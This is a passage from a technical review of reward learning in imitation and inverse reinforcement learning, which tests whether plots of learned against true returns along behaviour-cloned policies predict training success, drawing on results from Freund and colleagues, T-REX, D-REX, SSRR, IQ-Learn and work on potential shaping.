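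| Independent flows, no squashing | 0.203 / 0.290 | 0.082 / 0.014 | 0.126 / 0.030 | 0.026 / 0.010 | 0.017 / 0.017 | 0.090 / 0.072 |
| Expert's flow alone | −0.047 / −0.006 | 0.026 / 0.007 | −0.270 / −0.037 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.023 / 0.015 | −0.051 / −0.001 |

The mean results fit the one-way reading. The coupled flows have a good graph and reach expert level, while the independent flows have a poor graph and fail. RegularNet has a good graph but also fails, so it is a false pass, meaning a reward that looks good on the test trajectories but doesn't work in training.

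The coupled flows also did well in another team's experiments. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, ran the published code as a baseline for their own imitation method, again with one expert trajectory and five seeds. On HalfCheetah the coupled flows reached a return of 4,977, which is 1.115 times the expert's 4,463 and very close to the 1.122 in the table. On Walker2d they reached 5,040 against the expert's 6,717, a ratio of 0.75, somewhat below the original 0.854. Walker2d is the only robot on which the method clearly falls short of the expert in both sets of experiments, and nobody has published a graph for it that might show why.

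### The HalfCheetah column

All three graphs come from HalfCheetah, so the fairest comparison is with the HalfCheetah scores rather than the means. On HalfCheetah, the two failing estimators rank in the opposite order from what their graphs suggest. RegularNet, with the good graph, scored zero, while the squashed independent flows, with the poor graph, scored 0.642 without smoothing and 0.611 with it. This is a reading of the per-environment table, and the paper's text does not comment on it.

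The paper's captions label the plotted independent flow only as an "uncoupled flow", so it is unclear whether that version used squashing or smoothing. The order is wrong in every case, since even the unsquashed versions scored 0.203 and 0.290, but how misleading the poor graph was depends on which version was plotted. The standard deviation across seeds for the unsquashed flows was 0.183 without smoothing and 0.255 with it, nearly as large as the means, so some runs probably scored close to zero. The squashed flows were much more consistent, with standard deviations of 0.094 and 0.068.

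Freund's team and the DiffAIL team both took their HalfCheetah demonstrations from the set that Kostrikov and colleagues released. Assuming that the scores are returns divided by the expert's 4,463, the squashed independent flows' score of 0.642 is a return of about 2,870, which takes an average speed of at least 2.9 metres per second. That is real progress, and it contradicts the statement that an agent would have no incentive to make any. Still, the result isn't good, because plain behaviour cloning from one trajectory reached 2,782 in the DiffAIL experiments. Training on this reward therefore worked about as well as copying the expert without a reward, so the case falls short of a full false alarm, in which a reward that looks poor trains a good agent.

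HalfCheetah also accounts for most of the independent flows' overall score. Their mean is 0.158 over all five robots but only about 0.04 without HalfCheetah. Most of what remains comes from Hopper, where the standard deviation of 0.306 is more than twice the mean. One run at about 0.69 and four at zero would produce almost exactly these figures. The independent flows did fail, as the poor graph seemed to indicate they would, but mainly on the robots for which the team published no graph.

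### Agents that stand still

RegularNet probably doesn't imitate the expert better than the independent flows do on the other robots, even though its scores are higher. Walker2d's own reward includes one point for every step the robot stays upright. A robot that stands still for a full 1,000-step episode therefore earns about 1,000, which is 0.149 of the expert's 6,717. RegularNet's score on Walker2d is 0.149 without smoothing and 0.152 with it, and it barely varies between seeds.

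Hopper's reward includes the same bonus. The DiffAIL team trained a separate Hopper expert, which earned 3,402. Relative to an expert that good, standing still would score 0.29, and RegularNet scored 0.291 and 0.289. On Ant, which also gives one point per step but penalises effort more heavily, RegularNet scored 0.185, a little below the 0.24 a motionless robot would get. HalfCheetah gives no bonus for staying upright, and there RegularNet scored zero with a standard deviation of zero to three decimal places.

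The simplest explanation is that agents trained on RegularNet's reward learned to stand in place on most of these robots. If so, RegularNet's slightly higher mean (0.196, against 0.158 for the best version of the independent flows) comes from bonuses for not falling over, and is not evidence that the ranking of the two estimators in the graphs was correct.

RegularNet passed the test on the saved rollouts, giving higher learned returns to clones that ran faster, but an agent trained on a reward built in the same way barely moved. The graph could have shown this failure only if the clone's rollouts had included a motionless cheetah late in the series, when the estimator had already received many examples of good running.

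### Running faster than the expert

Agents trained on the coupled flows' reward finished 12% above the expert on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 1.5 percentage points, and the DiffAIL re-run finished 11.5% above. These results are odd because the fall in the coupled flows' graph beyond expert level suggests that the reward should keep an agent from overshooting.

One possible reason is that the fall does not become steep until the clone is well past the expert. Another is that the agent may gain some speed while keeping closer to the expert's movements than the clone does, and the graph shows only the clone's way of running faster. Either way, the point where the curve turns down was not a precise forecast of where the agent would end up.

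### Variants without a graph

Removing the squashing function from the coupled flows turned the best estimator in the table into the worst, with a mean score of −0.091. On Ant the score was −0.411, which means the robot earned a negative reward. Freund's team published no graph for this variant.

A graph for the unsquashed variant would have been the most informative one to add. This variant uses the same flows and formula as the method that works, and differs in a single component. It failed everywhere, including on HalfCheetah, so a poor graph would have been much better evidence that the test detects bad rewards than the graph of the independent flows. If the graph had looked good, the test would have wrongly passed a bad reward for a second time. The rollouts already existed, so adding the graph would have taken little extra work.

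The variant that uses only the expert's flow as the reward has no graph either. Its reward is $\log \rho_E$, without the agent's density, and it scored about zero or below on average. In the toy example from the previous section, every clone has the same spread, so an exact version of this reward would score each clone about 1.42 per step lower than the log density ratio does, and its graph would look just as good. The trained flow may have behaved differently because, like the independent flows, it had to score unfamiliar data. But the example shows that a BC graph may look equally good for two rewards that give an agent different goals.

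### How much three graphs can show

The published evidence is one graph per estimator on one robot, which Freund's team chose because it suits the test. The graphs could be much harder to interpret for a robot whose clones are as erratic as Walker2d's. The team don't report repeating the test with a second clone, whereas the training results have five seeds per robot.

The claim that many estimators have perfect graphs but fail in training rests on one published example, RegularNet, though the team may well have seen others while developing the method. The claim that a graph with no upward trend usually means failure also rests on one example, which got nearly two thirds of the way to expert performance on HalfCheetah.

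The paper gives no numerical score for any graph, so "good" and "poor" are judgements by eye. A rank correlation for each graph, computed up to the expert's return, would have shown how poor the independent flows' graph was and whether RegularNet's was as good as the coupled flows'. The appendix includes the two-dimensional plots for all three estimators, but the accompanying text discusses only those for the coupled flows and does not explain what went wrong with RegularNet.

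The graphs also cover only the main setting, in which the estimator is given a complete expert trajectory. In other experiments, the team kept only every 10th, 20th, 50th or 100th step of the trajectory. The coupled flows still did well on most robots, but on HalfCheetah some runs crashed and an older adversarial method, DAC, did better. These runs would have been a useful test for the graph, since the same type of estimator on the same robot worked in only some of them.

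### Later uses

No later paper seems to include a BC graph. As of March 2026, the citation database Scopus listed nine citations of the paper by Freund and colleagues, so few researchers have had a chance to try the test.

Work that took up the paper focused on the coupled flows. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), a survey, presents them as an example of using exact density estimates to compute a reward. DiffAIL used them as a baseline. It also examined its own learned reward directly by correlating the reward's returns with true returns, but didn't use a series of behaviour-cloned agents to do so.

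Work on similar rewards has mostly continued to test them by training agents. In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) build a reward from flow matching, a newer relative of normalizing flows that learns to move random noise gradually towards the data. A BC graph would have an obvious use here, because they worry that such an expressive model will overfit the expert's data and give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. To address this, they add a penalty that keeps the agent's actions close to those the flow model generates. They test the reward by training agents on it in six environments, with four seeds each, and comparing success rates and returns.

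## What have other studies found by plotting learned returns against true returns?

Researchers plotted learned returns against true returns for several years before the BC graph appeared, and Gleave and colleagues based a formal measure on such plots. In the earlier plots, every trajectory is usually scored with the same finished reward, whereas each point on a BC graph comes from a different estimator. Most of these studies also trained agents, so readers can check whether the rewards with better plots produced better agents. How informative a plot is also depends on whether its trajectories were held out, meaning they were not used to fit the reward.

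### Rewards learned from preferences

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. The annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more true reward in most runs, and a hired person in the others.

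After training, the team froze the agent and the reward model and plotted learned against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. Each plot therefore shows a single reward function. Annotators had judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, so nearly all of the play was new to the reward model. But every stretch came from one finished agent, so unlike a BC graph, these plots don't show how the learned reward scores a beginner's play.

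Learned and true reward agreed reasonably well in most games when the program made the comparisons, especially over 1,000 steps. When people made them, the learned reward failed to match the score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The three games with a poor match were also the ones in which human feedback produced clearly worse agents than the program's feedback.

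Plots that showed good alignment were less reliable. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained alongside the model. Their learned return kept rising while their game score collapsed. Yet the team describes the program-trained rewards as well aligned in Montezuma's Revenge and, over long stretches, in Hero. The plotted and frozen models both came from the most successful run. If they are the same models, the plots made two flawed rewards look well aligned. RegularNet failed in a similar way, but its reward kept changing during training.

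Learned and true returns agreed less closely over 25-step stretches than over 1,000-step ones, and the team says this allows an agent to exploit badly timed rewards. A behaviour-cloning graph for HalfCheetah sums rewards over 1,000 steps, so it could miss the same kind of error.

A plot can be more informative than the loss from fitting the reward, as in the racing game Enduro. The loss there stayed at more than four times its lower bound, because points accrue with speed and two almost identical clips can differ by a point. The learned reward did not capture such differences, but it penalised crashes. Learned returns tracked the score closely, and the agents reached about 1,200 points, compared with 641 for the human demonstrator.

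### Scoring behaviour better than the demonstrations

A reward that only ranks its own training data correctly is of little use to an agent that is supposed to improve on that data. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested this directly. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. For two trajectories with learned returns $\hat R_i$ and $\hat R_j$, of which $j$ ranks higher, the loss is

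$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat R_j}}{e^{\hat R_i} + e^{\hat R_j}}.$$

With learned returns of 1 for the worse trajectory and 2 for the better one, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the learned returns are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two returns, so the scale of the learned reward is arbitrary. The plots therefore rescale the learned returns to fit the range of the true ones. In practice, T-REX compares short pieces of trajectories, which gives it thousands of training pairs from a few demonstrations.

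For each robot, the team trained an agent on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They saved the policy 100 times during training and recorded one 1,000-step run from each save as a demonstration. These saved policies resemble the series of saved clones behind a BC graph, except that they come from reinforcement learning. In the hardest setting, T-REX received only the worst 9 runs for HalfCheetah and Hopper and the worst 12 for Ant.

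The plots include many runs that were not used to train T-REX, some far better than any demonstration. Learned and true returns correlated strongly for HalfCheetah and Hopper and less strongly for Ant. The table lists these correlations alongside the distances covered by the best demonstration, an agent trained on the T-REX reward, and an agent trained on the true reward.

| Robot | Agreement in the plot | Best demonstration | T-REX agent | Agent with true reward |
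|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | strong | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | strong | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant | weaker | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |

The plot with the weakest match between learned and true returns belonged to the agent that performed worst relative to the level achieved by training on the true reward. But the agents for the two plots with strong matches reached 24% and 95% of that level, and the team's description doesn't distinguish between the two plots. The comparison isn't exact, because the T-REX agents received the environment's usual penalty for effort on top of the learned reward.

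In another experiment, the team ranked the same runs by when the policy was saved instead of by true return. In most settings, agents trained on the resulting rewards did about as well as those trained using the true ranking. In the hardest HalfCheetah setting, for example, they covered 51.4, compared with 46.9 for the true ranking. So the assumption that later policies are better, which the BC graph also relies on, was accurate enough here to learn a reward from.

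Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations each. The agents' scores are the best of three random seeds.

| Game | Agreement in the plot | Best demonstration | T-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | accurate | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | accurate | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | accurate | 84 | 587 |
| Seaquest | accurate | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | accurate | 600 | 1,033 |
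| Pong | weaker | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | poor | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | weaker | 13,235 | 0 |

In all five games with accurate plots, the agent beat the best demonstration. It also did so in two of the three games with weaker plots, so in these games a weaker plot was little help in predicting whether the agent would succeed. This pattern is nearly the reverse of what Freund's team reported.

However, success here only meant beating bad demonstrations. In Pong, the agent still lost on average, and its learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, the agent found that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations.

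Passing the learned reward through a sigmoid, a function whose output is always between 0 and 1, may also have helped T-REX in Q\*bert. The agent earned a positive reward at every step, so it had a reason to stay alive whatever the network had learned. In a later study with a similar set-up, an agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step scored 17,074 in Q\*bert. An agent evidently doesn't need an accurate reward to get a high score in this game, so T-REX's result there is weak evidence that poor plots are harmless.

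### Cloned trajectories as training data

That later study, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), introduced D-REX, a method that removes the need for someone to rank the demonstrations. D-REX trains one clone by behaviour cloning, then runs it at different noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, the clone takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. D-REX ranks less noisy runs higher and fits a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss. For the robots, the team used 20 noise levels with five runs at each, all from a clone of a single mediocre demonstration.

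Freund's team also save a clone's trajectories at many levels of quality, but for a different purpose. D-REX uses the noise level as the label for training its reward, so agreement between the learned and true returns of these runs mainly shows that the fit worked and that the noise order was about right. The actual test in the D-REX plots is a second group of trajectories, recorded from PPO agents trained for longer than the demonstrator. D-REX reports relatively strong correlation across most tasks but gives no coefficients.

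The estimator's training labels for a BC graph only mark the saved rollouts as not the expert's. They don't rank the rollouts, so a rising graph cannot simply repeat them. But estimator $i$ is trained on rollout $i$ before scoring it, so the BC graph is not a held-out test. Scoring rollouts from a second clone would show how much the graph depends on this overlap.

Agents trained on D-REX rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three seeds. On HalfCheetah, the return rose from 188 to 973, a clear improvement but still a speed of only about one metre per second. The exception was Pong, where the agent scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

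One of Brown and colleagues' fixes is relevant to RegularNet, whose agents probably stood still. On Atari, the learned reward was often slightly positive just for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it. The reward model's training data from the noisy clones had no examples of a player doing nothing. They added four recordings of complete inactivity as the lowest-ranked demonstrations, which encouraged the agents to play. A BC graph could include such recordings too.

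### Does more noise mean worse behaviour?

D-REX depends on the assumption that a noisier clone earns a lower true return. The team's theoretical argument starts from a clone that picks the best action with probability $\beta$. With many possible actions, a random one is almost never the best, so the noisy clone picks a wrong action with probability

$$1 - \beta(1-\epsilon).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.8, the expected number of wrong actions in 1,000 steps is 200 without noise, 600 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 1,000 with fully random actions. This count always rises with noise. But the argument assumes that states are independent, and a wrong action can make a robot fall or make no difference, so the true return of a particular run does not necessarily follow the count.

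Brown and colleagues plotted average return against noise for two robots and seven Atari games and called the decline "near-monotonic", but they didn't count how often the noisier of two individual runs had the lower return. Two details suggest that exceptions were fairly common. On the robots, the team discarded pairs of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because this made learning more stable. On most Atari games, a little noise improved the behaviour, because a clone without any noise would get stuck and was unusable. In Breakout, for instance, a clone without noise might never release a new ball.

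A rough calculation for HalfCheetah supports the same conclusion. The clone's average return was −116, with a standard deviation of 180. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reports −282, plus or minus 80, for random actions. If returns are roughly normal, a fully random run beats a run of the noiseless clone about one time in five, and runs with closer noise levels would be misordered more often. The reward was still useful, perhaps because the noise averages out over many comparisons. In the T-REX experiments on Hopper, mislabelling up to about 15% of pairs did little harm.

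Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured the relationship between noise and return more widely, adding noise to well-trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. As noise increased, the average return fell along an S-shaped curve that fit almost perfectly (the mean $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.996). Ordering the agents by noise therefore ordered their average returns very well. However, these were trained agents, and clones are usually more fragile.

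They object to how D-REX spaces the learned returns. They prove that with three runs at three noise levels, the D-REX loss places the middle run's learned return exactly halfway between the other two, whether the middle run's noise level is 1% or 50%. The loss for each pair of runs is a convex function of the gap between their learned returns, so for a fixed gap between the outer two, the total loss is lowest when the middle return is equally far from both.

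Suppose noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% give true returns of 5,000, 4,900 and −280. D-REX would assign evenly spaced learned returns, such as 2, 1 and 0. Both rank correlations equal 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.87. An agent trained on such a reward would gain as much learned return by reducing noise from 1% to 0% as by reducing it from 100% to 1%.

Later papers question whether more noise reliably makes performance worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, argue that the damage from noise may be random, depending on whether it hits a critical moment, and that noisy runs cover only some of the ways to perform badly. They replace random noise with more systematic ways of making behaviour worse, and report that their learned rewards correlate with the true reward about as well as those of an existing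 method, or better. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

Noise would still be a reasonable fallback for making a BC graph when the clone's training is as erratic as it is on Walker2d. Adding increasing amounts of noise to one good clone gives a graded set of trajectories without relying on the order of training. A few runs in the wrong order would do less harm in the graph than in D-REX, because the graph's horizontal axis uses true returns.

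### Correlations and trained agents

Chen's 2020 study also reports correlation coefficients, which make rewards easier to compare. Its method, SSRR, trains an initial reward and agent with AIRL, adds noise to the agent, and scores the noisy runs with the initial reward. It then fits an S-shaped curve to these scores and trains a new reward to reproduce the curve's value for each run. The team compared SSRR with D-REX on three robots, using runs from the training data and unseen test runs. They scored each method's finished reward and then used it to train an agent. The table gives the reward's correlation with the true reward and the agent's improvement over the demonstration.

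| Robot | Correlation, SSRR | Correlation, D-REX | Improvement, SSRR | Improvement, D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.845 | 163% | 49% |
| Hopper | 0.940 | −0.023 | 192% | 89% |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.621 | 141% | 39% |

On all three robots, the agent trained on the reward with the higher correlation performed better. This is the clearest evidence for such plots among the studies here, but it covers only two methods, SSRR and D-REX. The two also learned from different data, since SSRR's noisy runs came from an adversarially trained agent and D-REX's came from a behaviour-cloned one. Chen and colleagues found that rewards learned from cloned runs were brittle in unfamiliar states.

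The Hopper row is puzzling because the paper's introduction gives D-REX a correlation of 0.797 there, while the results section gives −0.023. The team ran D-REX with several kinds of training data, which may explain the difference. If −0.023 belongs to the reward that produced the 89% improvement, the low correlation would be a false alarm, since a reward with almost no correlation still trained a fairly good agent.

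Garg and colleagues report some of the highest correlations. IQ-Learn doesn't fit a reward directly. It learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state, and then works backwards to the reward of a single step:

$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. On Hopper, with ten expert demonstrations, the Pearson correlation between the learned and true returns of whole episodes was 0.99. It was 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, a simple method that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the agent's. The description of this experiment doesn't specify which policy produced the episodes or whether they were held out. This matters because a high correlation is much easier to get over runs that range from beginner to expert than over runs that are all near expert level. Longer Hopper episodes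 also earn more, which alone can raise the correlation.

Across tasks, IQ-Learn's correlations have little to do with how well its agents performed.

| Task | Correlation | Agent's return | Expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 3,529 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 | 5,154 | 5,098 |
| Pong | 0.67 | 19 | 21 |

IQ-Learn's agent matched or nearly matched the expert in all three tasks, even in Pong, where the correlation was modest. On Hopper, the higher correlation went with the better agent, as GAIL's agent reached 3,322. However, IQ-Learn's policy comes from the same Q-function as the reward, so these returns don't show how well a new agent would do if trained on the recovered reward. The team adds that the recovered rewards depend on how the environment behaves, which makes them hard to reuse in a different one.

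*SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) extends this approach to a mixture of expert and worse demonstrations, and also reports a high positive correlation between the learned and true rewards. The demonstrations are already sorted into levels of expertise, and a term in the objective pulls the learned reward towards a reference reward that is higher for steps from better levels. A correlation measured on demonstrations from these same levels would therefore partly reflect the sorting. A stricter test would use trajectories from outside the sorted sets, preferably better than any in them, as the T-REX and D-REX plots do.

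## Does a poor graph mean that training will fail?

The data from Freund and colleagues give only limited support to the claim that a graph with no upward trend usually means training will fail, since the independent flows still reached about 64% of expert performance on HalfCheetah. Freund and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect failure, but it relies on an assumption about the space of policies that may not hold.

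### The local-maximum argument

Suppose that the learned reward is one fixed function and that clones with lower cloning loss always have higher true returns. Moving right along the graph then means copying the expert more closely. If the learned return rises all the way, the best clone also has the highest learned return. If it doesn't, and the curve is continuous, then either it falls throughout or it has a local maximum, a point that is higher than the points just before and after it. (A curve that falls and then rises has a local maximum at its left edge, at the worst clone.)

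Freund and colleagues argue that in both cases an agent that maximises the learned return may settle on a policy with a higher cloning loss than necessary. Only a perfect clone reproduces the expert, so an agent that settles on any other policy has failed to imitate it.

The team present this as a loose argument and qualify it. Reinforcement learning can get past some stretches where the learned return doesn't rise. The rewards also change during training. The rewards in the cloning run are built in the same way as those in a reinforcement-learning run, but they aren't the same rewards.

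Another problem with the argument is that a learner may not get stuck at a local maximum on the graph. The clones follow a single path through the space of policies, and a learner may be able to keep increasing the learned reward by leaving that path.

### A dip that traps nobody

A small example shows the difference. Let two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe a policy, with the expert at (1, 1), and let the returns be

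$$\text{learned} = -(x-1)^2 - 4(y-1)^2, \qquad \text{true} = -4(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2.$$

Both returns are highest only at the expert's policy. The only difference is that the learned return penalises errors in $y$ more heavily than errors in $x$, while the true return does the reverse. Suppose cloning passes through four policies.

| Clone $(x, y)$ | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −5 | −5 |
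| (0, 1) | −4 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | −1.36 | −1.69 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The true return rises at every step, while the learned return dips at the third clone. This dip makes the second clone look like a local maximum on the graph, but a learner at (0, 1) can raise its learned return from −1 to 0 without a dip by increasing $x$ and keeping $y$ fixed. The learned return has only one peak, so a learner that takes small steps in the steepest direction will reach the expert from any starting point.

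A learner that starts at (0, 0) corrects $y$ first and $x$ later, and its true and learned returns both rise throughout. When its true return reaches −1.36, the same as the third clone's, its learned return is about −0.39, compared with the clone's −1.69. The dip comes from the order in which the clone corrected its errors, which differs from the learner's.

### Are there real traps?

The example has a conveniently simple landscape, but a general result points the same way. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a fixed reward, a continuous path connects any two policies without the return ever dropping below the lower of the two. They construct the path by mixing visits. If two policies visit state-action pairs with frequencies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, there is a policy $\pi_\alpha$ that visits them with frequencies $\alpha\rho_1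 + (1-\alpha)\rho_2$. Average reward depends only on these frequencies, so

$$J(\pi_\alpha) = \alpha J(\pi_1) + (1-\alpha) J(\pi_2),$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward per step. The same path works for every reward function. If the expert beats a clone on both the learned and the true reward, both rise in a straight line along the path from the clone to the expert. A dip in the graph therefore doesn't show that the learner has no upward route.

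A similar argument applies to the exact log density ratio, even though that reward changes with the agent. KL divergence is convex, so the agent always gets closer to the expert as its mixture of visits shifts from the clone's to the expert's. For example, a policy whose visits are half the clone's and half the expert's has at most half the clone's divergence from the expert.

These results hold only under strict conditions. Zeng's team assume a finite number of states and actions, and that every policy keeps visiting every state. For neural networks, they also require the first layer to have at least twice as many units as there are states, which they admit is impractical for large problems. HalfCheetah has infinitely many states, so the results don't cover it. Even where a rising path exists, a training algorithm may not find it.

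*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) shows that a learner can get stuck even on a very simple task. The agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a small reward in a second corner and a larger one in a third. About 25% of the runs ended at the smaller reward, even though the team computed the gradient exactly and so eliminated sampling noise. The policies there lay in a very flat region, where the gradient was almost zero. This is probably because an agent that nearly always heads for one corner seldom visits the states on the way to the other, which violates the assumption that every policy keeps visiting every state.

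When the team added an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, and gradually removed it during training, no run ended at the smaller reward. The algorithm in Freund's experiments, soft actor-critic, also has an entropy bonus, which may help its agents get past a dip.

The benefit of randomness depends on the robot, however. On Hopper and Walker2d, when the policies acted very randomly, Ahmed's team found straight paths that rose steadily from a poor policy to a good one. They found no such path on HalfCheetah, the only robot with published BC graphs. A curved path may still exist, and the team warn that optima that look isolated along one line can be connected elsewhere. But their results give no reason to assume that randomness will get a HalfCheetah agent across a dip.

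They also describe a test that could help interpret a dip. It changes a policy's weights slightly in many random directions and measures the return after each change and after its opposite. If the return falls both ways in every direction, the policy is probably at a local maximum. Someone with a suspicious BC graph could apply this test to the clone at the peak, using one fixed estimator to score all the changed policies. This takes extra episodes but no reinforcement learning. Even if the return always fell, this would only suggest a local maximum, because in a large network random directions can easily miss the few that increase the return.

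### How potential shaping can turn a graph upside down

Even a graph that falls throughout can be a false alarm, because very different reward functions can have the same optimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), proved this for potential shaping, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

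$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They also proved that any other added term can change the optimal policy in some environment.

The reason shows up in the discounted return. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Over $N$ steps, only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

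The start doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and the term for the last state shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. A BC graph, however, usually plots undiscounted returns. Without discounting, the terms no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t + \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Phi(s_t).$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, each visit to a state subtracts 1% of that state's potential from the total reward. A policy that spends its time in states with high potential can therefore look bad.

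Suppose two policies, A and B, run for 1,000 steps from the same starting state. A earns a true reward of 1 per step and B earns 2. The potential is 0 at the start and in all of A's states, and 200 in all of B's later states. Shaping doesn't change A's rewards. B gets 2 + 0.99 × 200 = 200 for its first step and 2 + 0.99 × 200 − 200 = 0 for each step after that.

| Policy | True return | Undiscounted learned return | Discounted learned return |
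|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 100 |
| B | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |

The graph slopes downwards, yet an agent that trains on this reward with a discount factor of 0.99 correctly prefers B. The graph slopes downwards because A's states and B's differ in potential. Any potential above about 111 on B's states would reverse the order of the learned returns. If every state had a potential of 200, each step would lose 2, and the learned returns would be in the right order, with −1,000 for A and 0 for B.

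Gleave and colleagues found a related false alarm with ordinary trajectories. In their task, a point moves along a line. One reward is given only near the centre, while another adds a shaping term based on distance from the centre. Both have the same optimal policies, but over episodes of random actions, the distance between their returns was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of only about 0.37. The cause was the random starting position, which makes $\Phi(s_0)$ differ between episodes. Discounting alone therefore removes the effect of shaping from a plot only if all trajectories start in the same state.

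### Which learned rewards are likely to have shaping?

Demonstrations alone cannot rule out potential shaping. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what a reward-learning method could learn even from unlimited data. They point out that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it can change the undiscounted reward totals in a BC graph.

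For example, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) show in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a simple version of AIRL learns the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's usual behaviour in that state. When the dynamics are deterministic, the advantage equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, where the potential is the expert's value function. Their full method adds a separate network to absorb the shaping, but the reward must depend only on the state for the method to recover it up to a constant.

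Shaping is a more plausible explanation for a poor graph from AIRL than for one from Freund's estimators. An exact Freund estimator can differ from the log density ratio only by a constant, so it cannot add arbitrary shaping potentials.

Shaping is not always harmless. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that it can change the optimal policy when episodes end. In the paper's counterexample, an agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the state before them has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent picks the worse state for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of the last state to zero fixes this, but a learned reward may not meet that condition.

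Long episodes help too. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, derive how long an episode must be for the best policy to stay the same. For potentials between 0 and $\Phi_{\max}$ and true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, it is enough that

$$N > \log_\gamma \frac{V_1 - V_2}{\Phi_{\max} + R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the discounted values of the best and second-best policies. If A and B are the only choices, the fraction is 100/400 and 138 steps are enough, so 1,000 leave a wide margin. If the second-best policy were only 0.1 behind the best, the agent would need about 825 steps.

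### Successful agents with bad-looking rewards

In the maze experiment, Gleave's team compared learned and true returns for one of their two AIRL rewards over a mixture of random and expert trajectories. The distance they report corresponds to a correlation of about −0.86, so better trajectories mostly got lower learned returns. This correctly indicated a problem with the finished reward, on which new agents failed, but it was a false alarm for the original agent, which had trained successfully on a series of earlier rewards. A BC graph tries to avoid this mistake by using a different estimator for each stage. A flat line from GAIL's last discriminator isn't a sign of failure either, because after a fully successful run it would give every clone the same score.

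Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out, is a more extreme exception. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. A plot of learned against true returns would be flat for the zeros and would fall in a straight line for the negated rewards. On Hopper, agents trained on these rewards often did better than the policies that made the recordings, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. The team found similar effects with five algorithms on dozens of data sets.

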